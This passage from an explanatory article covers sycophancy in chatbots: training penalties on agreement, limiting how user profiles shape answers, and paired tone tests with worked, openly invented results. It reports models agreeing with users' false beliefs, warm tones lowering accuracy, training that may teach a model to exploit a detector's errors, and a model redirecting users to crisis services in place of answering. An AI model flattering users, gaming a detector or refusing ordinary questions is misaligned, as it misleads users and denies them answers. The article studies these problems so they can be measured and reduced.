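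The penalty is the smallest fix because it changes only how often the model agrees. Changing which corrections the model gives would move it further from the ordinary RLHF result without reducing agreement. If training has made a warm correction three times as likely as a cool one, it stays three times as likely. In theory, then, the penalty doesn't make the model's corrections colder.

In practice, the developer has to know which messages contain false beliefs and which replies agree with them. Agreement can be implicit, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a penalty for each message would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose one penalty for all messages with false beliefs. That controls agreement on average but not on every message. It also only prevents training from increasing agreement,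 so a base model that already agrees too often will still do so. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder penalties.

A developer can also penalize agreement too heavily. In one run described in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a small model's sycophancy fell to exactly zero, but its accuracy fell to about 50% on questions with two possible answers. A model that always gave the same answer would do about as well on both measures, since the user couldn't sway it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy can also make a model less able to change its answer when it should. The penalty should therefore leave the model free to accept a good correction from the user.

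### Limiting what a profile can affect

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. A system could store style preferences separately from everything else. For Leah's question about honey, it could supply "chatty about bees" and withhold "prefers natural remedies". Supplying only style preferences wouldn't work for every request, because some facts about a user change the right answer. If Leah asks what she can eat, the chatbot needs to know her allergies but not her opinions on diets.

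The system could also write an answer without the profile and then adjust its tone. Rewriting can drop a warning, so a separate check should compare the claims in the two versions. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest detecting sycophancy by comparing a reply with one written without context. They also recommend showing users which remembered details shaped a reply and letting them turn personalisation down.

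### Asking one question in every tone

In a paired test, the chatbot answers the same factual question in each tone it can use, and graders compare the answers. The questions should resemble those of real users and allow free-text answers, since the Oxford models' errors barely showed up on general benchmarks. Graders should mark missing warnings as well as false statements. Someone also has to check that the tone changed, because a chatbot that uses the same tone every time will pass easily.

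The following results are invented. A developer asks 500 questions, once with a cool tone and once with a warm one.

| | Warm reply correct | Warm reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cool reply correct | 400 | 42 |
| Cool reply wrong | 18 | 40 |

The cool replies are right 442 times (88.4%) and the warm ones 418 times (83.6%), a loss of 4.8 points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 7.8 points. Only the 60 questions where one reply is right and the other wrong can show an effect of tone. The cool reply is right on 42 of these and the warm reply on 18. If tone made no difference, they would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand.

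The developer then repeats the test with a belief added to each question:

| Message | Cool replies correct | Warm replies correct | Loss from warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 88.4% | 83.6% | 4.8 points |
| With a false belief | 81.0% | 70.0% | 11.0 points |
| With a true belief | 92.0% | 93.0% | −1.0 point |

A false belief lowers the cool version's score by 7.4 points and the warm version's by 13.6, so warmth makes the chatbot easier to mislead. The test also includes true beliefs because a chatbot that had learned to contradict everyone would do well with false beliefs and badly with true ones.

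Accuracy on emotional messages should be measured separately. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after factual questions. Llama 8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. Emotion also made the models more honest under pressure, so its effect on accuracy isn't always bad.

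The developer should decide on the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before running the test. If the limit is two points, 500 questions aren't enough, because the margin of error in this example is about three points. If 12% of questions again had different results in the two tones, the developer would need about 1,150 questions for each kind of message to reduce the margin to two points.
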